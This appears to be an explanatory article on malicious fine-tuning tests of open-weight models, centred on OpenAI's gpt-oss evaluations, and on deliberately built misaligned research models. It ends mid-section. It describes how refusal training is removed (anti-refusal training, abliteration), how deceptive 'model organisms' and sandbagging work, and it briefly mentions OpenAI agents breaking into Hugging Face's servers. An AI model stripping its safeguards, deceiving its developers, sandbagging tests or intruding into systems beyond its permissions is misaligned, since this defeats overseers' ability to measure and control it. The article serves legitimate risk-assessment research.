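# Malicious fine-tuning tests of open-weight models and the danger of deliberately misaligned fine-tunes

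## What are malicious fine-tuning tests and misaligned research models?

A malicious fine-tuning test is an experiment that an AI developer runs on its own model before releasing its weights. The developer further trains a copy of the model to be as capable as possible of causing harm, then measures how dangerous the copy has become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method under that name at OpenAI, which used it on gpt-oss, a pair of language models it released in August 2025.

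Misaligned research models come from a different line of work. A model is misaligned when its behaviour or goals conflict with what its developers and users want. Researchers who study how such a model might deceive people often have no naturally occurring example, so they deliberately train a bad behaviour or goal into an ordinary model. They call the result a model organism of misalignment, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for the laboratory.

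### Open weights

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, but the finished file is about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single large graphics processor. Many people can therefore afford to run a model that few organisations could pay to train.

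Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can only send text and get text back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper, users can adapt them, and outsiders can study them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on closed models wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attack.

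The disadvantage is that nobody can take back an open-weight release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work and people keep sharing them. The developer also cannot monitor what the copies do or stop users from switching off any filters that came with them.

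A developer therefore has to find out whatever it wants to know about the danger of an open-weight model before releasing it. Thinking Machines Lab had just released two such models when it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The paper accepts that release is irreversible and concludes that a developer must assess both the model and how ready the world is for it.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and narrower body of material than the original training used.

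In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, someone collects prompts and writes the desired answer to each. The training program computes how probable the model currently makes that answer, shifts the weights slightly to make it more probable, and repeats this for every example. The model learns to imitate the examples, so their quality matters a great deal.

Reinforcement learning needs no written answers. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and the training program shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning raises log p(y | x), the log-probability of a given answer y to a prompt x, while reinforcement learning raises the average reward r(x, y) over the answers that the model itself produces. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate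 many attempts, but it can lead to solutions that no one has demonstrated. The same procedure works whether the trainer rewards correct proofs, successful break-ins on a practice network, or compliance with requests that the model used to refuse.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters take less, because the trainer leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. For example, a square table with 2,880 rows and columns, the width of gpt-oss's internal representation, holds about 8.3 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, needs only 46,080, or 180 times fewer. The correction can take only a restricted form, but that is often enough to change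 a model's manner or its willingness to do something, and academic groups commonly work this way.

### Refusals and their removal

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the original training text for harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, to keep the model from learning it. OpenAI then trained the model to decline requests for things like illicit advice. This refusal training changes the model's responses but doesn't remove whatever knowledge it has, so undoing it doesn't require teaching the model any biology.

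Anti-refusal training directly undoes a model's refusal training by fine-tuning it further to comply. Earlier researchers had done this with supervised examples. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

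People can also edit the weights directly, a practice known as abliteration. Safety training leaves patterns in the weights that the model uses to recognise harmful requests, and an editor can find these patterns and cancel them. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scores models out of 100 for how consistently they refuse requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the original version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta introduced in 2024, scored 97 and the abliterated version about 3.

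People share models modified in either way as "uncensored" versions, so users don't have to modify a model themselves. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, said in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the open-weight models they evaluated. She added that getting information out of a model is one small step toward an attack, since the attacker still has to obtain materials and then build, test and release something that works.

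### Capability and propensity

A locksmith can open most of the front doors on her street, but she doesn't go into her neighbours' houses. Her capability is what she can do when she tries, and her propensity is what she tends to do when she is free to choose. You could measure her capability by timing her as she opens a lock, but you would learn nothing about whether to leave her your keys.

A language model that refuses to answer a test question can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. One of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used asks for long written answers about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. Treating the zero as a sign of ignorance would have badly underestimated what the weights contained. The increase doesn't measure only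 the effect of removing refusals, though, because the fine-tuned model also had extra training in biology. The OpenAI team attribute the gains from that training run partly to compliance and partly to new skill.

The Llama result comes closer to isolating propensity. Tech Against Terrorism's score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer. Cancelling a refusal pattern also doesn't give the model new facts about attacks. The fall from 97 to 3 therefore reflects a change in the model's propensity to comply, and the model is small and weak by current standards.

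Misaligned research models differ from their starting models mainly in propensity, which their makers set out to change. Malicious fine-tuning tests, by contrast, measure capability.

### Why developers test a modified model

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama), estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that these figures describe only the version the developer released. A determined attacker would change it, first by removing the refusals and then, with enough skill and money, by training it in the dangerous subject. Their test imitates both steps. In the following sections, "measured ceiling" means the best score the model reaches in a subject under this test.

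OpenAI had written the principle into its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that governs how the company handles severe risks, a few months earlier. The framework calls for evaluators to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model. They should use a variant that almost never refuses and the best available supporting tools, and should fine-tune the model if the company is going to release the weights. Because these techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later.

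A score needs a standard to stand against, and OpenAI's is the High threshold. A model reaches High when its capabilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and by severe harm the company means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition differs by subject:

- In biology and chemistry, a High model gives meaningful help to novices, people with only basic technical training, so that they can create a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
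- In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

A third tracked subject is AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in this category if its help is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer. Critical, the level above High, covers capabilities that open a new kind of route to severe harm. These definitions come from the framework's second version, which applied when OpenAI tested gpt-oss and found it below High in biology and cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

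A developer must add safeguards before deploying a closed model that reaches High. For an open-weight model, reaching High comes close to ruling out release. The safeguards OpenAI lists against malicious users are refusals that withstand attack, monitoring of use, and restricting access to trusted people. Once the weights are public, a user can train the refusals away, and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor choose who has them. The decision to release the weights therefore depends heavily on whether the highest capability measured in testing falls below High.

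The same document distinguishes severe harm that a malicious user causes with the model from severe harm that a misaligned model causes autonomously. Malicious fine-tuning, as Wallace and colleagues set it up, simulates the malicious user.

### Why researchers build misaligned models

The case for deliberately building misaligned research models goes back to *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a research proposal by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They objected that the most worrying predictions about AI rested almost entirely on argument. For example, a model could perform well in training so that its developers deploy it, and then pursue a different goal, or it could behave while people watch closely and cheat where they don't. Nobody had a clear example of either, and a model that deceived its developers well would be hard to find.

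A model built to deceive avoids this problem because the researcher already knows the answer. In one experiment they sketch, the researcher labels every training conversation as training, tells the model what the label means, and instructs it to tell users that it hates them. The model also gets a private space for reasoning, which the researcher removes before scoring. Training then rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Afterwards the researcher changes the label to deployment and checks whether the hostile goal is still there. If ordinary safety training removed the deception in every such model, that would be evidence that such turns are unlikely in practice. If it didn't, researchers would have a model on which to test other remedies, and something to show governments and rival companies. The authors had in mind the scientific consensus that made an international agreement on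 the ozone layer possible.

A misaligned research model is stronger evidence the less its researchers did to produce the misaligned behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scale of realism. At the bottom, a model shows the behaviour because someone trained or prompted it to, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the top, the behaviour appears even though the training was designed to discourage it.

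They also addressed the objection that this work means "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". They argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm even if deceptive, and still failed tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running unaided. The researchers would only fine-tune existing models, and did not expect this to make them much more capable. As long as nobody released the results publicly, they thought, the remaining risk was that a model might manipulate the researchers or break out of its data centre. They also said the work was best done early, on the smallest models that could show each failure.

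Some of this is out of date. The remark about weak models was true at the time, but in September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed one of the company's models at the Critical level in cybersecurity for the first time. That model is closed, but open-weight models have also become much stronger. The condition about release no longer always holds either, since some research groups now publish their misaligned models for others to download. The argument now depends mostly on the claim that fine-tuning adds little capability. In 2023 that was an expectation that had not been measured, and malicious fine-tuning tests might provide a measurement.

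A misaligned research model is one of many models people can make from the same weights. In a malicious fine-tuning test, testers search those models for the most dangerous one. Does the test's result therefore cover the misaligned research model?

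## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning, and what did it find?

OpenAI trained two versions of gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. It compared them with o3, a closed model of its own that it had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. The biology version scored below o3 on most tests, and the cybersecurity version barely improved on the model it started from. The model card reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence internally, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either subject even after this training. How much weight that conclusion can bear depends first on how thoroughly the testers searched for dangerous capabilities.

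### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect harmful training data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can train gpt-oss much further but cannot build a model of the same quality from scratch.

That is a generous budget. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, so renting the chips at an illustrative $2 an hour would have cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The figure leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries, and an attacker with the money would still need the expertise. The attacker in this test looks much more like a well-funded company than a hobbyist with a rented graphics card.

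The testers also used OpenAI's internal reinforcement learning software, which the company uses to train its own reasoning models and which most attackers lack. They did not expect dramatic gains from it, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. They were looking for improvements in particular dangerous skills.

The experiments covered biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, where the team thought gpt-oss was too far below High for fine-tuning to matter. In every experiment, the model ran at its highest reasoning setting, which lets it work longest before answering. The team used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while the model card's scores come from the released version. The paper's numbers are therefore not exactly comparable with the model card's, and the two documents disagree in a few places.

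### Separating willingness from skill

Both dangerous versions had to comply with requests, so Wallace and colleagues used anti-refusal training. The researchers also evaluated a copy that had received only this training, alongside the released model and the fully trained one. The comparison helps show how much of a gain comes from the model's new willingness to answer and how much from the further training.

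The released model's refusals had little effect on most of the tests. Most of the biology questions use harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the model answered them. It refused often on only one of the team's main biology tests, which asked long-form questions about creating biological threats. It never refused on the cybersecurity tests.

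### Training the biology version

OpenAI trained the biology version to answer questions while using a web browser, because its earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. Since gpt-oss could already use a browser, the training focused on improving that skill. The model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found.

The training data included public and internal question sets in biology and chemistry. OpenAI built one of the internal sets with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to cover tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up in the lab and rarely write down. The data also included the anti-refusal examples and browsing exercises from Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports.

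The team also made a training set for debugging protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments, because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest below human experts at this task. They had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. Wallace and colleagues consider it a strength of the test that putting together some of this material takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

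### The biology results

OpenAI's biology results come mainly from four tests. For each test, the table shows the expert score that OpenAI used as a standard and how the fine-tuned model did.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Find and fix an error in a published protocol | 54% | Below experts, below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below experts, below o3 |
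| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Below experts, about level with o3 |

OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA as short-answer questions, which are harder. Each question describes a protocol with a serious error and the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. The protocols are public, which weakens the test because a model may have seen them in training. A model with a browser could also look them up, so OpenAI blocked the relevant sites.

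TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, avoids the problem. PhD scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used and that are not available online, and devised three errors for each. Twelve independent experts then answered one question per protocol. The baseline of 36.4% is the 80th percentile of their scores.

The long-form test covers five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and another language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI found that all the models it tested, including the open-weight models from other companies, could put together information on all five stages once they no longer refused.

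The baselines are less exact than they look in the table. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI describes it in the model card as a consensus baseline and puts the median expert at 42%. All the models scored below both figures, so this discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The choice of baseline matters more on Tacit Knowledge. The 80% baseline is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the model card beat that.

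So the fine-tuned model is good at answering written biology questions and poor at working out why an experiment failed. This is somewhat reassuring, because many experiments would fail for someone trying to make a pathogen for the first time. But the tests compare the model with experts, and the High threshold concerns novices. A model can be worse than a PhD biologist at debugging a protocol and still help a novice a great deal. None of these tests measured how much further a novice gets with the model's help.

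### The comparison with o3

The fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of the four tests, Tacit Knowledge, and by one point. In the model card, o3 scores higher on this test as well. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. They reasoned that people can often get around a closed model's refusals, with prompts designed to defeat them or by splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces, so the unrestricted model gives an upper estimate of what an attacker could extract.

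The argument is that gpt-oss is below High because it is mostly below o3, which is itself below High. This is less reassuring if o3 was only just below High, and METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that reviewed the study for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the threshold. By its account, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. Performance on ProtocolQA could therefore decide whether a model counted as High, which is why several of the reviewers' recommendations concerned this test.

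In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a closed system that can browse and carry out tasks, as High in biology. The threshold for High, as OpenAI was applying it, therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent. Gpt-oss scored slightly below o3, which puts it below the threshold but doesn't show by how much.

### The comparison with other open-weight models

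Wallace and colleagues gave special weight to what gpt-oss would add beyond the models people could already download. They compared it with three such models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The last two came out during the study.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four models, but only slightly. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, its differences from all three were small enough to be due to chance. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than the other models even before the extra training.

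The comparison favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. To get some idea of how much a browser would help DeepSeek's model, the team tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on it. The other models' worst-case capabilities are therefore higher than their scores in this study. This supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it also means that the study measured a worst case only for gpt-oss.

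### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new biotechnology, which had four automated tests of its own:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test asks about the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, asks about problems that come up in virology experiments. Human experts average 22% on the original, which includes photographs. Because gpt-oss can only read text, all models took a version made up of the 101 questions that need no image.
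- World-class Biology consists of 70 open questions that only a small number of specialists could answer, often because they depend on rare knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 across the four tests, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio finished testing before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the results don't include those models.

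OpenAI's model card is more reassuring than the study, which found that the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3. The card says SecureBio found the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Both statements may be right, since SecureBio's wider assessment also included biological design tasks, exercises for AI agents and manual probing by experts. But the study gives scores for only one part of that assessment, and on that part the model had nearly caught up with o3.

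### Training the cybersecurity version

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges. These are puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player must break software or a code to obtain a hidden string of text, the flag. They suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the model has found the flag.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 cybersecurity challenges, which were high-school level, university level or had no difficulty rating. The team used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test so that the model could not score well by remembering challenges it had trained on.

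The model had a browser and a command line with common security tools. People publish solutions to old competition challenges, so the model could have used the browser to look up answers. To prevent this, the team had o3 compile a list of sites with solutions and blocked them all. They also blocked any page that contained the flag and most pages that named the challenge. They saw no cases of cheating with the browser.

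The second, harder kind of test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out an operation from beginning to end, finding weaknesses and using one to reach the next. OpenAI had four easy ranges and one of medium difficulty, in which the model has to move between several of an online shop's machines and exploit a different weakness along the way. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for these tests but expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

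### The cybersecurity results

Training helped very little. On the professional challenges, the score rose slightly, an increase that could be due to chance, and stayed below o3's. OpenAI puts the gap at three percentage points, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve attempts.

Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints, according to both Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's model card. The results with hints are less clear. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero unless they had hints, which consisted of a rough plan of attack, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

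The scores of 0% are good evidence that these models could not run an attack on their own in 2025. The team interprets them this way too, reasoning that a model that fails here lacks skills an autonomous attack would require. But the scores don't show which model was the most capable or how close any of them came to succeeding. If fine-tuning had taken gpt-oss from hopeless to nearly competent on these networks, its score would still have been 0%.

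Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain in cybersecurity by comparing it with biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. In cybersecurity, there were no refusals to remove, and the browser was nearly useless. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful for the task only 4% of the time.

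OpenAI also looked at why the model failed, and found that the cause was mostly weak general competence at long tasks rather than a lack of security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, formatted its tool calls incorrectly, made too little use of the hints, and dropped promising approaches too early. Sometimes it gave up and guessed. gpt-oss had already had a great deal of training in long tasks before the malicious fine-tuning, so a few hundred hacking puzzles could not add much.

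The explanation is plausible. If general competence was the bottleneck, gpt-oss's highest measured cybersecurity performance was low mainly because the starting model was mediocre at long tasks. Another model that managed its time and tools better might score much higher with no more security training.

### Other ways to raise the scores

The team tried several alternatives to see whether reinforcement learning had missed something. In biology, asking the model each multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

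For cybersecurity, OpenAI tried supervised fine-tuning, training gpt-oss to imitate a predecessor of o3's successful attempts at some of the training challenges. When that did not help, the researchers suspected that the examples were too unlike gpt-oss's own writing and had gpt-oss reword them first, which didn't help either. They also had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. Wallace and colleagues report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points, and that none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

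An attacker can also just try again. To estimate how far persistence would get one, the team fitted a curve to the results on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and p is its chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its failures. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is smaller, repeated attempts help less. A model with a 10% chance of success on one attempt would reach 75% after 14 attempts if α were 1, but would need 174 attempts if α were 0.5.

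For gpt-oss, the curve gave 367 attempts to reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive. It is rough because the formula always approaches 100% eventually, so it doesn't account for challenges that the model would never solve. Someone searching public source code for flaws on their own machines can make that many attempts, as Wallace and colleagues point out, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't.

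### METR's review

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang commented on the method as outside reviewers before the release. According to METR's published account, OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, another closed OpenAI model, on which the team had first tried the method. The reviewers also met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the recommendations into account.

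OpenAI would consider only recommendations that related to catastrophic risk, improved either the search for dangerous capabilities or the set of tests, and took no more than 14 working days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the urgent ones led to substantial changes in the biology work. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran all the models. METR also asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors. In three others, METR asked OpenAI to define the attacker's resources, show how scores change with more computing at test time, and separate refusals from inability. METR counts all five as done.

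The published counts of how many recommendations OpenAI adopted do not match. METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17, but METR's own table shows 8: five of seven on drawing out capabilities, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and not the single suggested safeguard. In the model card, OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers together, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. METR may have misread that 9 as a count of its own recommendations, or it may have added to its 8 an item that it classes as partly addressed.

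That item, the sixth urgent one, matters more than the arithmetic. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

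Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not whether those scores justify the conclusion "below High". Registering a threshold in advance is meant to stop a company from moving it after seeing the results, but this reassures only people who can see the registered threshold. METR suggests that a developer could at least show its thresholds to external reviewers before running the tests.

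METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says that the process did not alter its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. It removed a discussion of how the published paper differed from the earlier draft on the thresholds, which were the subject of the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met. OpenAI asked for the removal because it considers drafts confidential.

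OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider people with greater resources than the threat model allowed, whether or not they meant harm. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own business and then publishes the new weights. Anyone who fine-tuned the start-up's model, including a researcher who wanted a misaligned one, would begin from a more capable model than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI's test would not show how dangerous the result could be.

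### What the team thought they might have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small and patchy. In cybersecurity, for instance, they had plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no real examples of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Their tools were also basic. Other researchers had raised hacking scores by having one AI agent keep track of the plan and assign tasks to others. Specialised software or a combination of several models might also have helped.

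The researchers also note that reinforcement learning is good at improving how a model reasons, but much of what makes a model dangerous in biology is what it knows. An attacker could continue pretraining the model on biological texts, including the sort that OpenAI had filtered out. The team did not try this, though they saw little sign that the filtering had limited the model's abilities.

The comparisons also have limits. Some scores are uncertain by several percentage points, especially in cybersecurity, and how gpt-oss compares with experts and other models varies from test to test. The scores don't measure some things that would matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

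OpenAI is inconsistent about whether its results are upper or lower bounds. In the biology part of the model card, it describes the conditions as designed to test the "upper-bound capabilities of the model". In the cybersecurity part, it warns that the results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them substantially. They are lower bounds in both subjects, because the most dangerous version of a model that a team finds only shows that the maximum is at least that high.

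The paper's abstract ended differently when it appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the original abstract, from August 2025, the authors wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The ending thus changed from a report of how OpenAI had used the results to a claim about harm. Because that claim concerns net new harm, it relies on the comparison with other open-weight models that OpenAI had not fine-tuned.

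## Why might that result also limit what a misaligned fine-tune can do?

A misaligned research model made from gpt-oss cannot be more capable than the most capable model anyone could make from the same weights. If OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning came close to that maximum in biology and cybersecurity, the misaligned model should also be below High in both, whatever goals its makers gave it.

The argument below is a reconstruction. Wallace and colleagues do not mention deliberately misaligned models, and nobody else seems to have published the step from their test to such models. Other researchers have published parts of the argument. The closest is a remark in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a model too weak at hacking to cause harm in the hands of a skilled human probably can't cause harm by hacking on its own either, even if it is misaligned.

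That remark concerns safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the system being too weak to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that this be true even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. The people who look for dangerous strategies must consider what both users and the AI system itself might attempt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". It lists refusal training under the same heading, but anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so only the claim of inability could still hold after release.

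### The argument step by step

Take a starting model and fix a budget of money, data and skilled labour. Let F be the set of all models that someone could make from the starting model within that budget, and let s(f) be the average score of a model f on a test of one dangerous subject, when it tries. The true maximum, U, is the highest score in F:

U = max s(f), over all f in F

Suppose someone makes a misaligned fine-tune, g, within the budget. Even if they trained it to lie to its users or sabotage their code, g still belongs to F, so s(g) ≤ U.

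Nobody can calculate U, because F contains far too many models to try. Testers train a few of them and report the best score, the measured ceiling M. The model with that score is also in F, so M is a lower bound on U (M ≤ U), but the size of any gap between them is unknown.

The elicitation gap, E, is the distance they have left to climb: E = U − M. Putting the pieces together gives

s(g) ≤ M + E

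This is certain, but it is only useful to someone who can say how large E might be. M by itself sets no upper limit. (The scores have to be averages because a model can get lucky on a single run, and testers who pick the best of several noisy results will tend to pick a lucky one.)

A commenter on the forum post *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thinks testers can't strictly guarantee that no future technique will get more out of a model, but could give a range with a probability attached. For example, a developer might say it is 95% confident that nobody within the budget will beat M by more than ten points. Such an estimate is difficult to make. Britain's AI Security Institute describes drawing out a model's abilities as part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

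The argument has one advantage over testing the misaligned model directly. A model trained to deceive might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The limit M + E comes from other members of F, so the misaligned model cannot lower it by sandbagging.

### What has to be true

The inequality is about test scores, and it covers only the models in F. It supports a conclusion about the harm a misaligned model can do only if all of the following are true:

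- The makers began with the same starting model as the testers.
- Everyone who worked on the model spent, in total, no more than the budget.
- Nobody used more help from stronger models than the testers allowed for.
- The model has the same tools as in the test, or worse ones.
- The tests measure every skill that matters for the harm.
- Harm rises only with those skills.

The budget has to include everything spent on modifying the model, no matter who spent it. If one group spends a million dollars improving gpt-oss and another spends a thousand making the result misaligned, a limit estimated for a thousand dollars doesn't apply. In METR's example, a biology start-up publishes a heavily retrained gpt-oss, and its spending could push the total past even OpenAI's seven-figure budget.

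The same money also buys more as methods improve, so F grows over time. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse a model. This works if the testers are at least as dangerous as those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists it represents, and it would keep up with them by reading the same published research. But no team can represent the entire machine-learning research community.

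The reassurance about published research also depends on the team continuing to test. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, and attackers can read research published since then. A developer can repeat the tests on an open-weight model, but it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded if the scores rise. *Safety Cases* requires a system to remain incapable throughout its deployment, and the deployment of an open-weight model has no end.

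Help from stronger models can take a misaligned fine-tune outside F. Casper and colleagues say a worst-case estimate should consider several ways of altering a model, including distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and merging, which combines the weights of several models. Both can bring in abilities that someone else paid to develop. OpenAI's testers used some help of this kind, from o3 and one of its predecessors, but they did not simulate someone distilling a much stronger model into gpt-oss today.

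Casper and colleagues also mention pruning, which deletes parts of a network, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. Models altered in these ways do belong to F, because they need no outside help. But testers rarely try these methods. Research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, and even fine-tuning has too many settings for anyone to try them all. Each untried method is a reason to allow for a larger E.

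The conditions on skills and harm are different because they concern what the scores mean. A misaligned model might be good at something the tests leave out, such as persuasion. It might also do great damage without much skill if people give it access to important systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent millions of orders into the market within 45 minutes.

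### Biology and cybersecurity together

OpenAI did not report on a version of gpt-oss trained in both biology and cybersecurity, but its separate results for the two subjects can still limit how well such a model could score. Suppose the true maximum scores in F are U_bio in biology and U_cyber in cybersecurity. On a graph with one subject on each axis, every model in F would fall inside a rectangle with its top right corner at (U_bio, U_cyber). There may be no model at the corner itself, because money spent on biology training can't also be spent on cybersecurity training.

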